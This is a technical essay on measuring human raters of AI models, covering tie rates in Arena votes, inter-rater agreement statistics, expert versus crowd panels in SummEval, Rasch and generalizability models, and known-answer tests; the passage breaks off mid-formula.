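Two studies of Arena votes seem to contradict each other about what draws show. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked at 106,000 votes on text models, 24,000 on models that search the web and 30,000 on models that interpret images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each dataset were draws. They argue that draws depend mostly on the prompt, and that rating systems are wrong to treat a draw as evidence that two models are equal.

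They first tested how much draws help with prediction. A program went through the votes in order, predicted each result from the ratings so far, and then updated the ratings. When it skipped the updates for draws, its predictions improved by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system, even though it still had to predict draws. Skipping the same number of votes at random made no difference. The gains were small in absolute terms. On the web-search data, for example, Bradley–Terry accuracy went from 46.3% to 47.3%.

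In the threshold model, a tie is equally likely whether A is ahead of B or B is ahead of A by the same amount, so a single tie doesn't show which of the two is better. Skipping ties should therefore do little harm to a ranking, even if ties are more common between models of similar quality.

Tang and colleagues then had an AI model, GPT-4.1, grade 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If 35% of votes on other prompts were draws, about 48% would be draws on the easiest. The most subjective prompts produced fewer draws, and the other grades made no significant difference. Tang and colleagues report no human check of GPT-4.1's grades.

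But the gap between the two models' ratings hardly affected how often raters called a draw. Across all 106,000 text votes, draws were about equally common at every gap, except in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps, where they were only 4% to 11% less likely.

The appendix to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* has evidence to the contrary. Across Lee's 34 well-sampled pairs of models, the median tie rate was 11.4%. It was 21.1% among pairs with a margin of 0.10 or less, though there were only six such pairs. The correlation between tie rate and margin was −0.575. With only 34 pairs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.75, but the link is unlikely to be due to chance.

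The size of the gaps between models explains most of the conflict. Lee's pairs were mostly lopsided. At their median margin of 0.32, the better model won 82% of decisive votes, which requires a d′ of about 1.1. The threshold model does predict fewer ties at that distance, about 16% if equal models tie 21% of the time. The actual drop was larger, perhaps because models of similar strength also tend to write similar answers.

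For smaller gaps, the same model predicts almost no change in the tie rate. If equal models tie 35% of the time, a gap of about 100 Arena points should lower that only to 33%, a ratio of 0.94. That ratio is within the range Tang and colleagues found for their widest gaps. So ties become rarer when one model is much better, but the gap has no visible effect among models of roughly similar strength. Across Arena's current top ten, the predicted change is about a tenth of a percentage point.

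The two studies also measured different things. Lee averaged hundreds of votes for each pair before calculating the correlation, which removes most of the noise from individual prompts and voters. Tang and colleagues looked at single votes, where that noise dominates. They may also have counted "both are bad" votes as draws. They describe only three possible outcomes of a vote, and their 30–40% draw rate is close to the combined share of ties and "both are bad" votes in Chen and colleagues' data (35.7%). If so, their draws mix cases where both models answered equally well with cases where both failed.

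Thurstone's model can also explain why prompts matter so much. On an easy factual question, two models may give the same answer in nearly the same words, so whatever makes a reader like or dislike one answer applies to the other too. The reader's impressions of the two answers then rise and fall together, and the perceived difference stays near zero. With d′ = 0 and τ = 0.5, a correlation of 0.8 between the impressions raises the tie rate from 28% to 57%. Raters who report these ties are correctly judging that the answers are alike.

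### How to collect ties that mean something

The most useful precaution is to record and analyze "tie" and "both are bad" votes separately. According to Chen and colleagues, a "both are bad" vote means that neither answer met the voter's standard. These votes can become more common because prompts get harder or voters expect more, even if voters are just as able to tell answers apart. If ties fell from 20% to 15% of votes while "both are bad" rose from 15% to 20%, the combined figure would stay at 35% and hide both changes.

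Published analyses often discard this detail. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), for instance, drops "both bad" votes and counts a tie as half a win for each model. That is reasonable for ranking models, but the resulting scores can't be used to estimate τ. Anyone who might study the raters later should keep all four counts for each pair of models.

Detecting a difference between two models takes about the same total number of votes whether ties are dropped or counted as half-wins. Lee reports that counting them as half-wins shrinks the margin of a pair near the bottom of the range from 0.133 to 0.105, and concludes that the evaluation would need more votes. But a half-win also varies less than a win or a loss, which roughly offsets the smaller margin. Ties still make models harder to rank, because a tie doesn't show which model is ahead. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence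 and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, found that Bradley–Terry rankings take more comparisons to settle when ties are frequent. In one of their tests, on software that detects abusive comments, 88% of the comparisons were ties.

This may be a reason to use forced choice, which removes the tie button so that everyone has to pick a winner. Forced choice sets τ to zero, so the share of votes for A depends only on d′, and an evaluator can compare results over time even if raters become more hesitant. In taste tests of sparkling water, ballots with and without a "no difference" option have given similar estimates of d′ for the same drinks.

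But detecting a d′ of 0.1 would take about 3,300 votes with forced choice, compared with 2,700 when raters can declare ties and have a threshold of 0.5. The tie button filters out votes that would be little better than coin flips. Among the ties in the first row of the earlier table, the rater's faint impression favours A, the better answer, only 53% of the time. Raters who have to choose without a clear impression may also rely on something irrelevant, such as which answer is longer. If they do, a weak preference for length will look like a judgement about quality.

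A compromise is to keep the tie button and ask raters who press it which answer they would pick if they had to. The evaluator then has the ordinary vote, an estimate of τ, and a forced choice for every comparison. If raters who pressed the button pick the better model more often than chance, they can detect differences that they aren't confident enough to report.

The interface should stay the same while the evaluator is comparing tie rates. Relabelling "tie" as "about equally good", or making the button larger, could easily change τ enough to hide any change in sensitivity. If a redesign is unavoidable, the evaluator can show the old and new versions to randomly chosen halves of the voters for a few weeks. Both halves judge the same mix of models and prompts, so any difference in tie rates comes from the design.

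Finally, evaluators should split tie rates by prompt difficulty. Using the figures above, suppose that very easy prompts produce 48% ties and all others 35%. If the share of very easy prompts grows from 10% to 30%, the overall tie rate rises from 36.3% to 38.9%. That rise is larger than the one from complete loss of sensitivity in the three-row example, even though the raters haven't changed. The split also shows where the ties are. When two strong models tie on simple arithmetic, both probably got it right. When they tie on a research-level proof, the answers may be equally good or the raters may be unable to judge them, and the evaluator has to check the proofs to find out. The method for grading difficulty also needs to stay fixed, because a newer AI grader may rate more of the prompts as easy.

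## Measuring whether raters agree, and on what

When raters split evenly between two answers and few call a tie, having them vote again on the same pair can often show whether they saw no difference or disagreed about which was better.

Suppose models A and B each win half of the decisive votes. If every prompt splits raters evenly, two raters who judge the same answers agree 50% of the time, as they would if they flipped coins. But the overall vote would also be even if half the prompts favoured A by 80–20 and the other half favoured B by 80–20, perhaps because A is better at code and B at prose. On any one prompt, two raters would then both choose the favourite 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both choose the other answer 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree 68% of the time.

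In general, if a share p of raters prefers A on some prompt, two randomly chosen raters agree on it with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)²

Preferences for A and preferences for B both raise this figure, so they can't cancel out as they do in a win rate. But the figure depends on the square of the preference's strength, which makes mild preferences hard to detect. If prompts favour one model or the other by only 60–40, agreement is 52%. At the usual 5% significance and 90% power, distinguishing 68% agreement from the 50% expected from coin flips takes about 77 prompts with two votes each, while distinguishing 52% takes about 6,600.

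Agreement between raters misses one case, in which opposing preferences cancel out. Suppose half of the raters like A's style and vote for A 80% of the time on every prompt, while the other half do the same for B. Two raters agree 68% of the time if they have the same taste and 32% if they have opposite tastes, which averages 50%. To find this split, the evaluator has to ask the same person twice.

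| What raters see | A's share of votes | Two raters agree | A rater repeats an earlier vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half the prompts favour A by 80–20, half favour B | 50% | 68% | 68% or more |
| Half the raters favour A by 80–20, half favour B | 50% | 50% | 68% |

The evaluator should also shuffle the order of the answers separately for each rater. If A always appeared on the left, raters who couldn't tell the answers apart but tended to pick the left one would agree more than half the time.

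### Allowing for agreement by chance

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. It is hard to interpret alone, because the agreement that chance would produce depends on how often raters use each button. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement we would expect if each rater kept the same overall shares of A, B and tie votes but assigned them at random. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The 68% agreement in the example gives a kappa of 0.36. Fleiss's kappa extends the measure to more than two raters.

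If 35% of votes are ties and the rest split evenly, chance agreement is 33%, and a raw agreement of 50% gives a kappa of 0.25. Chance agreement is higher when raters strongly favor one model. Two raters who each choose A 90% of the time will agree on 82% of comparisons by chance, so a raw agreement of 82% gives a kappa of zero. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) warns that kappa can be low for this reason when raw agreement is fairly high.

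Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, even when some don't judge every item. As *mimeo* (2026) explains, it can also handle unordered labels and ordered scores. An evaluator who treats A, tie and B as an ordered scale can therefore count a disagreement between A and a tie as smaller than one between A and B.

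In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments. Pairs of raters agreed 56.0% of the time, and alpha was only 0.118. By the formula above, we would see about this much agreement if each comparison split people 67–33.

Raters match their panel's majority more often than they match each other. *SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) had three listeners choose the better of two speech recordings, and a randomly chosen listener matched the majority in 85.8% of cases. Three people flipping coins would score 75% on this measure, because each person's own vote helps decide the majority. Pairs of listeners agreed in about 72% of cases, compared with 50% for coin flips.

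Checking which kind of disagreement is most common also helps. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged the same 120 pairs of AI answers with a moderate alpha of 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one person had called a tie and the other had named a winner. When both named a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. These raters mostly differed on when to call a tie, and less often on which answer was better. The study had dropped a sixth person for agreeing less with the others, which tends to raise agreement whether or not that person was a poor judge.

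Scores on a scale are harder to interpret when most of them are high. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, analysed ratings of AI-written summaries on a seven-point scale. Two raters gave the same score for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time, but weighted kappa, which penalises larger gaps more heavily, was only 0.50. Most raters gave many sevens. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that the summaries may have been that good, or the raters may have been unable to tell the levels apart.

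### Why open arenas can seldom measure agreement

All of these statistics need at least two votes on the same pair of answers, but an open arena usually has only one, as Lee's check of Arena data showed. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, audited 13 datasets to see whether they could reveal disagreement between two groups of raters. Chatbot Arena lacked several raters per item, items that both groups had judged, and separate, identifiable groups. Some datasets collect several ratings per item but publish only part of them. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 keep the three annotators who agree most out of as many as five, which makes their raters look more reliable than they were.

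According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), datasets used to train models on human preferences typically record the prompt, the answers and the choice, but don't reliably record who made it. Without that record, nobody can tell whether votes are split because raters have different preferences or because they chose at random.

One reason arenas collect a single vote per prompt is that the person who wrote the prompt knows what the answer is for, while a second rater has to guess. If someone asks for a short explanation to read to a child, a second rater may prefer a more thorough answer, and the two will disagree even if both can easily tell the answers apart. In video contests, Arena lets only the person who wrote the prompt vote. This avoids the problem and keeps votes independent, but it makes agreement between raters impossible to measure.

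An arena could avoid this problem by setting aside a few hundred prompts that need no private context and showing each prompt's stored answers to several visitors. Five votes on a prompt give ten pairs of raters to compare, although the comparisons aren't independent. The rest of the site could continue as before.

### Asking the same person again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how consistently people judge strong models. Participants compared two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries. The same model (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5) wrote both answers but had access to facts about the participant for only one of them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

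Raters preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of cases. Ignoring ties, that is the consistency we would expect from someone who picks the answer they favour four times out of five. When the first vote was "much better", 73.9% of repeat votes were for the same answer, compared with 58.6% when it was "slightly better". Thurstone's model predicts this, since noise can more easily reverse a small perceived difference. But the sample is small, so the true overall figure could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 77%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

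The researchers had also used an AI model to select pairs with substantial differences. People might well be less consistent on ordinary arena pairs, where the answers are often more alike. But the participants could choose "about the same", so a rater answering at random would have repeated the original choice less than half the time, and 68% is further above chance than it would be with only two options.

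Similar inconsistencies appear in existing datasets. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that typical annotators, not just a few careless ones, routinely gave scores at least 15 points apart to similar prompts and answers. This is weaker evidence than a true retest, because a small change to a prompt can justify a different score.

A retest overstates raters' consistency if they remember their first vote. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had a similar problem when retesting AI judges. The service that ran the models returned stored copies for 99.8% of the first repeat verdicts, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. After Anand fixed this, the AI judges were still more self-consistent than human experts, and far more so than crowdworkers.

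### When raters agree but can't separate the systems

Raters can agree on a mistake. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gives an example from the Infinity-Chat dataset, in which two AI models explained what a linear graph is (a set of points connected in a single line). One answer was correct. The other included the false claim that every point must have two connections, which describes a closed loop and contradicts the answer's own example, where the two end points have one connection each. Twenty-five people rated the quality of both answers out of five. The correct answer averaged 3.20 and the faulty one 3.92, and the scores for the faulty one were also closer together. This is a single pair, which the paper uses to make a point about similarity, but it shows that agreement can be a poor guide to correctness.

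Narayanan found a more systematic case in SummEval, a benchmark that Fabbri and colleagues published in 2021. It contains 1,600 summaries, one from each of 16 summarisation systems for each of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

| Across the four qualities | Three experts | Five crowdworkers | Expected by chance |
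|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of one rater with the rest of the panel | 0.60–0.93 | 0.61–0.63 | 0 |
| Variance explained by the system | 18–34% | 0.6–1.2% | 0.9% |
| Variance explained by the article | 5–23% | 11–16% | 6.2% |

One crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not rating at random. But they rated all 16 systems about equally good. Which system wrote a summary explained only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's average scores, no more than chance would produce. The experts saw large differences between the same systems, and their average scores hardly correlated with the crowd's (0.01 to 0.07).

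An evaluator would not have found the problem from agreement statistics. The experts scored in two rounds. In the first, their alpha was 0.41, below the crowd's 0.49, so an evaluator choosing a panel by first-round agreement would have chosen the crowd. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 in the second round, when they could see each other's earlier scores.

Narayanan tested several explanations for the disagreement. The crowdworkers' overall scores barely correlated with the experts' overall scores either (0.07), so it wasn't just that crowdworkers gave a general impression instead of scoring each quality separately. Length had almost no correlation with the crowdworkers' scores, so they weren't simply rewarding longer summaries. Scores from an AI judge, Qwen2.5-32B, correlated 0.55 with the experts' scores on average and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. This is some evidence that the experts' scores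 reflected real features of the summaries, although length influenced the AI judge.

Narayanan concludes that the crowd responded to features of the article that all its summaries shared, but this can explain only part of the agreement. Article and system together explain about a sixth of the variation in the crowd's average ratings, while estimates of the panel's reliability imply that more than four-fifths of that variation is consistent between raters. So most of what the crowdworkers agreed on was specific to individual summaries, and the study doesn't identify what it was.

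A data error could produce the same pattern. If the crowd's scores were matched to the wrong summaries of the same article, crowdworkers would still agree with each other and scores would still differ between articles, but the systems would get similar scores and the crowd's scores wouldn't match the experts'. There is no direct evidence of such an error. Narayanan confirmed that the data reproduce published agreement figures, but those figures would be the same with or without the error.

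Even without an error, the result comes from one dataset of systems older than today's chatbots. The two panels also followed different procedures, so the result doesn't show that crowdworkers are less skilled. The experts' second round may have increased both their agreement and the differences they reported between systems. SummEval does show that a panel can pass the usual reliability checks while its scores contain no detectable information about which system is better.

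### Calculating the system variance share

The figures for variance explained by the system are values of η² (eta squared), the system variance share. If x is the score of one answer, x̄_s the average score of system s, x̄ the overall average, and n_s the number of answers from system s, then

η² = Σ_s n_s (x̄_s − x̄)² / Σ (x − x̄)²

The numerator adds up how far each system's average is from the overall average, and the denominator does the same for every individual score. A value of 0 means all systems have the same average, and a value of 1 means the system completely determines the score.

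Random scores produce an η² above zero because the averages of different systems will differ a little by chance. For k systems and N answers, the expected η² is (k − 1)/(N − 1). With SummEval's 16 systems and 1,600 summaries, that is 0.9%. Grouping the same summaries by their 100 articles raises it to 6.2%, so about that much of the variation in the crowd's ratings that seems to come from the article could be due to chance.

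A permutation test checks whether the observed η² is larger than chance would explain. The evaluator shuffles the system labels among the answers, recalculates η², and repeats this a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which η² is at least as large as it was with the true labels. Narayanan used 2,000 shuffles and found p-values from 0.17 to 0.81 for the crowd and below 0.001 in every case for the experts. When every system has answered the same prompts, shuffling labels only within each prompt makes the test more sensitive, because differences in prompt difficulty can't add noise.

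For votes between just two models, η² adds no information beyond the win rate. If each winning answer scores 1 and each losing answer scores 0, η² equals 4δ², so a gap of 20 Arena points gives an η² of about 0.3%. η² is more useful for scores on many systems.

A low η² may also mean that the systems are close in quality. In Anand's study, AI judges scored answers to four sets of prompts. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the system's share of the variance fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of the four sets. A similar figure from crowd raters would therefore not show that they were worse than other judges. SummEval is informative because another panel found large differences among the same summaries. An evaluator without a second panel can add answers from a much weaker model and check whether η² rises.

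### Finding out what raters have in common

If raters agree more than a known criterion can explain, they probably share another one. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) tested this with ten experts who chose between paired structures that a numerical score had also ranked. If two experts each vote against the score 30% of the time, for unrelated reasons, they should disagree with each other on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, of comparisons. If they disagree less often, they tend to vote against the score on the same comparisons.

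Some comparisons may be hard for everyone, which would also lead experts to make mistakes on the same ones. The researchers therefore made the prediction separately for groups of comparisons with similar score gaps. In 44 of the 45 pairings of experts, the two still disagreed less than predicted, by about eight percentage points on average. This suggests that they shared a criterion that the score lacked, although the size of the gap captures only part of what makes a comparison hard.

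The same method could work for chatbot votes, with answer length in place of the score. If raters choose the shorter answer on the same pairs more often than they would if they chose independently, they are probably noticing something besides length. The test would not show whether they are noticing accuracy or tone.

### Separating differences between systems from differences between raters

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how far a result depends on the particular prompts and raters in a study. Let σ²_s be the variance between systems. Let σ²_sp measure how much the differences between systems change from prompt to prompt, and σ²_sr how much they change from rater to rater. The remaining noise is σ²_e. If n_r raters each judge the same n_p prompts once, the reliability of the comparison is approximately

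G = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sp/n_p + σ²_sr/n_r + σ²_e/(n_p n_r))

If the four variances are 0.1, 0.5, 0.05 and 1, one rater with 30 prompts gives a reliability of 0.50. Unlimited prompts would raise it only to 0.67, because that rater's tastes never average out. Ten raters with the same 30 prompts give 0.80.

Anand measured this limit for AI judges. When judges scored answers to MT-Bench prompts from 0 to 5, the reliability of a single current judge could not exceed about 0.80, however many prompts it scored. When judges chose between two answers, the limit rose to 0.99, because they differed much less in which systems they favoured. That estimate comes from only 11 systems, but it supports using pairwise votes. But in these pairwise comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

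Generalizability theory can't detect a preference that all raters share. If everyone prefers long answers, a wordy model's advantage counts as a real difference between systems and increases G. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) notes that it takes additional evidence to show that ratings measure the intended quality.

The many-facet Rasch model deals with strict and lenient raters. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, write it as

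log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

The left side is the log odds of a score of c + 1 rather than c. On the right, θ is the quality of the answer, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the difficulty of doing well on the criterion being scored, and τ_c the difficulty of moving up from score c. (Here δ and τ are not the preference margin and tie threshold defined earlier.) The raters' work must overlap, because if one group scores only model A and another only model B, a strict group looks the same as a weak model.

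Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied a version of this statistical model to scores from 15 raters on summaries from 19 sources, including human writers. The language model T5 had the highest raw average. After the correction, two language models trained on human feedback ranked above it, one of which had been scored by an unusually severe rater. This ranking is tentative because they fitted the statistical model separately for each source, so the corrected scores may not be on a common scale.

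Severity matters less for pairwise votes, since a strict rater is strict with both answers, but differences in consistency still matter. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that many versions of the model assume all raters are equally consistent, and that newer ones relax this assumption. *Rating the Raters* (2026) treats a poor fit between the model and the scores as information about the raters or the questions, not as a reason to adjust the model until it fits.

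Reliability can be high even when two groups of raters disagree. Cong and colleagues applied the model to all eight SummEval raters together and got a reliability of 0.86, which they considered high, although the two panels' average ratings are almost unrelated. When they used only the three experts, the correlation between the human quality estimates and those of larger AI judges rose from 0.41 to 0.69.

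The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index is simpler and rates one judge at a time. The psychologists Weiss and Shanteau introduced it in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), on the reasoning that an expert must respond differently to different things and similarly to similar ones:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

For chatbot answers, discrimination could be measured as the variance of a rater's average scores across different answers, and inconsistency as the variance of repeated scores for the same answer. A rater who gives every answer a 4 has no discrimination, and one who scores at random has high inconsistency. The ratio of discrimination to inconsistency is similar to sensitivity (d′), which is the ratio of perceived difference to noise.

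The index needs no correct answers, so it is easy to use, but raters can score well on it without judging what they were asked to judge. A rater who scored answers purely by length would do extremely well. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. A geography student can rank storms consistently without knowing what they would do to an aircraft, and the three groups' scores on the index did not differ significantly. Flight experience made no difference to the scores either.

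## Testing raters on pairs where the better answer is known

The crowdworkers in SummEval agreed with one another, but their ratings didn't distinguish the systems. An evaluator can catch this kind of failure by showing raters pairs in which one answer is known to be better, either because the pair was constructed that way or because an independent check confirmed it. The share of raters who choose the better answer in these pairs is the most direct measure of sensitivity (d′). If their votes split evenly, it can't be because the answers are equally good.

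In Thurstone's model, the better answer wins with probability Φ(d′/√2). Running the formula backwards turns the proportion of correct choices into a d′:

d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct)

Here z(p) is the same as Φ⁻¹(p).

| Proportion correct | d′ | Equivalent gap in Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.18 | 35 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 70 |
| 76% | 1.0 | 200 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 382 |

The formula assumes that raters have to pick a winner and that the better answer appears equally often on each side. A precise estimate also requires many votes. Sixty correct choices out of 100 are compatible with a d′ from about 0 to 0.7, while 600 out of 1,000 narrow the range to 0.25–0.47. The votes should cover many different pairs, because a thousand votes on five pairs only show how raters handle five particular errors.

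### Building the pairs

The simplest method is to copy a good answer and plant an error in the copy. But if the two texts are otherwise identical, raters can find the error by looking for the one sentence that differs, which they can't do with answers from two different models.

A more realistic test starts with two correct answers, X and Y, that were written separately. Half of the raters see the pair with an error planted in Y, and the other half see it with an error planted in X. Suppose 70% choose X when Y has the error, but only 40% choose Y when X has it. The z values of these proportions are 0.52 and −0.25. Dividing their sum by √2 gives a d′ of 0.19 for the error, and dividing their difference by √2 gives 0.55 for a general preference for X. The error barely affects these raters' votes, much less than their preference for X does. Asking raters after the vote to mark any mistakes they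 found would show whether they missed the error or saw it and didn't mind.

Crowd raters can do very well when someone shows them where to look. *PlaylistEval* (2026) gives two answers to each of its questions about very long videos, one of them intended to be better. Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged each of 152 pairs, and 93.0% of their choices matched the intended answer, for a d′ of about 2.1. The majority chose the intended answer in 147 pairs. However, the researchers had underlined the differences between the answers and used an AI model to find the relevant moments in the videos, which is help that Arena voters don't get. Testing the same pairs with and without the underlining would show how much of the difficulty comes from finding the differences rather than judging them.

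AI models can plant errors in bulk, but the errors need checking. *FLAWS* (2025) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to insert errors into scientific papers, then removed unsuitable ones in several steps. One step eliminated nearly all of the implementation errors GPT-5 had inserted. The errors left after such filtering may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own. People also disagreed, in 32 of 285 cases, about whether AI models had identified the planted errors.

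Evaluators can also have raters compare a model with a weakened version of itself, such as one with less time to reason or without a document it needs. The two versions tend to write in a similar style, so raters can't rely on style. But the full version is only better on average. If the weakened version gives the better answer to 10% of prompts, a perfect judge would choose the full version 90% of the time, and an evaluator who expected 100% would underestimate the raters.

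When a problem has a definite solution, the evaluator can ask one model the same question many times and pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. This avoids artificial errors, though a correct answer may rest on faulty reasoning. The evaluator should also balance the pairs for superficial features, because if the correct answers are usually longer, for example, raters can score well without checking anything. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people who evaluated AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations.

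Finally, raters who know that every pair contains an error will search harder than ordinary voters. How often targets appear can greatly affect accuracy. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment in which the typical annotator was wrong more often than right in the two blocks with the most extreme target frequencies. An arena could mix a few unmarked known-answer pairs into its ordinary contests and correct the false statements after the visitor votes.

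### Entering the same model twice

The opposite test uses two copies of one model under different names. Any gap between their scores must come from chance or a fault in the system, such as one copy appearing on the left more often.

For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to Arena in March 2025 without disclosing that they were the same. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which made the model. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers argued more broadly that companies could test several versions in private and publish only the best score. The experiment suggested that a company could gain from this even if all its versions were identical.

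LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. (It gave the lower score as 1,054.) The arithmetic supports this. With intervals of about ±21 points around each score, the gap has a standard error of about 15 points, so two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. But Singh and colleagues are right that luck can help a company that publishes selectively. Choosing the higher of two such scores would add about six points on average. LMArena puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that it disappears as new votes come in.

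A gap can still be statistically significant when the intervals overlap. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, and they scored 1,097 and 1,059. Their intervals overlapped too, but the gap was about 2.2 times its standard error, which would pass an ordinary significance test.

One pair of copies isn't enough to check whether Arena's intervals are the right width. With 20 pairs, we would expect about one gap to be larger than 1.96 standard errors. If five were, the intervals would probably be too narrow. Singh and colleagues used only two copies to limit how much of the voters' time they used.

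If raters also compare the copies directly with each other, those comparisons provide the placebo pairs needed to estimate the tie threshold. None of this tests sensitivity, since there is no difference between the copies for raters to find.

### The psychometric function

A single percentage from a known-answer test depends on how large the differences were. The same raters might choose correctly 95% of the time when the errors are glaring and 55% of the time when they are subtle. Researchers who study perception therefore plot the proportion correct against the size of the difference, and call the resulting curve the psychometric function. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* writes it in a form equivalent to

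ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · F(x)

Here x is the size of the difference, and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The guess rate γ is the proportion raters would get right by guessing, which is 0.5 when there are two answers. The lapse rate λ is the proportion of choices raters get wrong even when the difference is obvious, because they misread something or press the wrong button.

Suppose the evaluator plants between one and ten false statements in one of two long answers. Assume also that F follows a bell curve centred on four errors with a spread of two, and that the lapse rate is 4%.

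| False statements in the worse answer | Raters who choose the better answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 4 | 73% |
| 6 | 89% |
| 8 | 95% |
| 10 | 96% |

The threshold is the size of difference that raters can detect with some agreed level of success. For a choice between two options the convention is 75% correct, which *Perception of saccadic reaction time*, a study of how people perceive the timing of their own eye movements, also uses. To find the threshold, draw a horizontal line at 75%, see where it meets the curve, and read off the value of x below that point. In this example it is about 4.2 false statements. For a bell-shaped F with centre μ and spread s, the same value comes from

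x₇₅ = μ + s · z(0.25 / (0.5 − λ))

The curve levels off at 1 − λ, or 96% here. Lapses can be common even among careful people. *ASTEROID*, a clinical test of 3D vision, puts realistic lapse rates between 0.1% and 10%. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a reviewer examined 248 wrong answers people gave to questions written to make AI models fail, and attributed 244 of them to human error rather than faults in the questions or answer key. Some of those errors may have happened because the questions were hard, but the result is a reason not to assume that people always get easy questions right.

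It is best to estimate the lapse rate along with the rest of the curve. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* lets it vary between 0 and 10%, because a few careless errors can otherwise distort the other estimates. To estimate the lapse rate, the evaluator needs some pairs with obvious errors. If raters get only 70% of those right, they are probably not paying attention, and their results on subtle errors can't show much about their ability.

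The judge ceiling concerns how good the answers are, which is different from the level at which a curve flattens. To find the ceiling, the evaluator has to draw several curves, for example by putting the same kinds of error into answers about school physics, undergraduate physics and current research. Suppose raters choose correctly 85% of the time on school physics, 65% on undergraduate physics and 51% on current research, however many errors the worst research answers contain. Their ceiling then lies somewhere between undergraduate physics and current research. If the research curve does rise, but only for larger errors, raters have a higher threshold there and have not reached a ceiling.

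The difference in quality between the two answers, x, has to be measured without using the votes, for example by counting planted errors or the share of software tests that a program fails. Using the gap in Arena scores would be circular because those scores come from votes, so a difference that no voter perceives would count as zero.

### A test with historical writing

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing for a judge ceiling. The benchmark asks AI models to answer as a writer in a particular setting between 1831 and 1930 might have, such as a US Army engineer writing about coastal guns in 1861. Answers to its 346 hardest questions receive partial credit. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compares each answer with authentic passages and with less suitable alternatives. A Bradley–Terry calculation uses these comparisons to place the answer on a scale, and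 a second calculation converts that position into a probability that the answer fits its historical setting. The researchers fixed the scale so that an authentic passage of average strength gets a probability of 0.9.

Underwood and colleagues then checked whether people's preferences followed this scale. They chose 90 questions and took answers from two models for each, varying both the gap between the answers and their average quality. Six people made forced choices, with two judging each pair. The two judges agreed on 66.7% of pairs, and individual choices matched the scale's ranking 68.9% of the time. Both figures would probably be higher for a random selection, because the researchers deliberately included many close pairs. In earlier work, they had found that readers could tell authentic passages from AI imitations when they saw the two together, but not necessarily when they rated a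 passage alone.

A statistical model fitted to people's choices predicted which of two answers they would prefer from the gap in quality between the answers and the midpoint of their quality. Applied to 13 AI models, it estimated that each 0.1 advantage in average score raised human preference for the higher-scoring model by five percentage points above an even split. The 95% interval excluded an even split for gaps of 0.11 or more. A 55% preference corresponds to a d′ of only 0.18, so people can detect a difference of 0.1 over many answers but would often miss it in a single pair.

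Underwood and colleagues do not report whether average quality mattered, which is the result that would bear on a judge ceiling. If raters were close to their ceiling, the same gap would influence them less when both answers were good. A suitable model would be

log odds of choosing A = b₁·g + b₂·g·m

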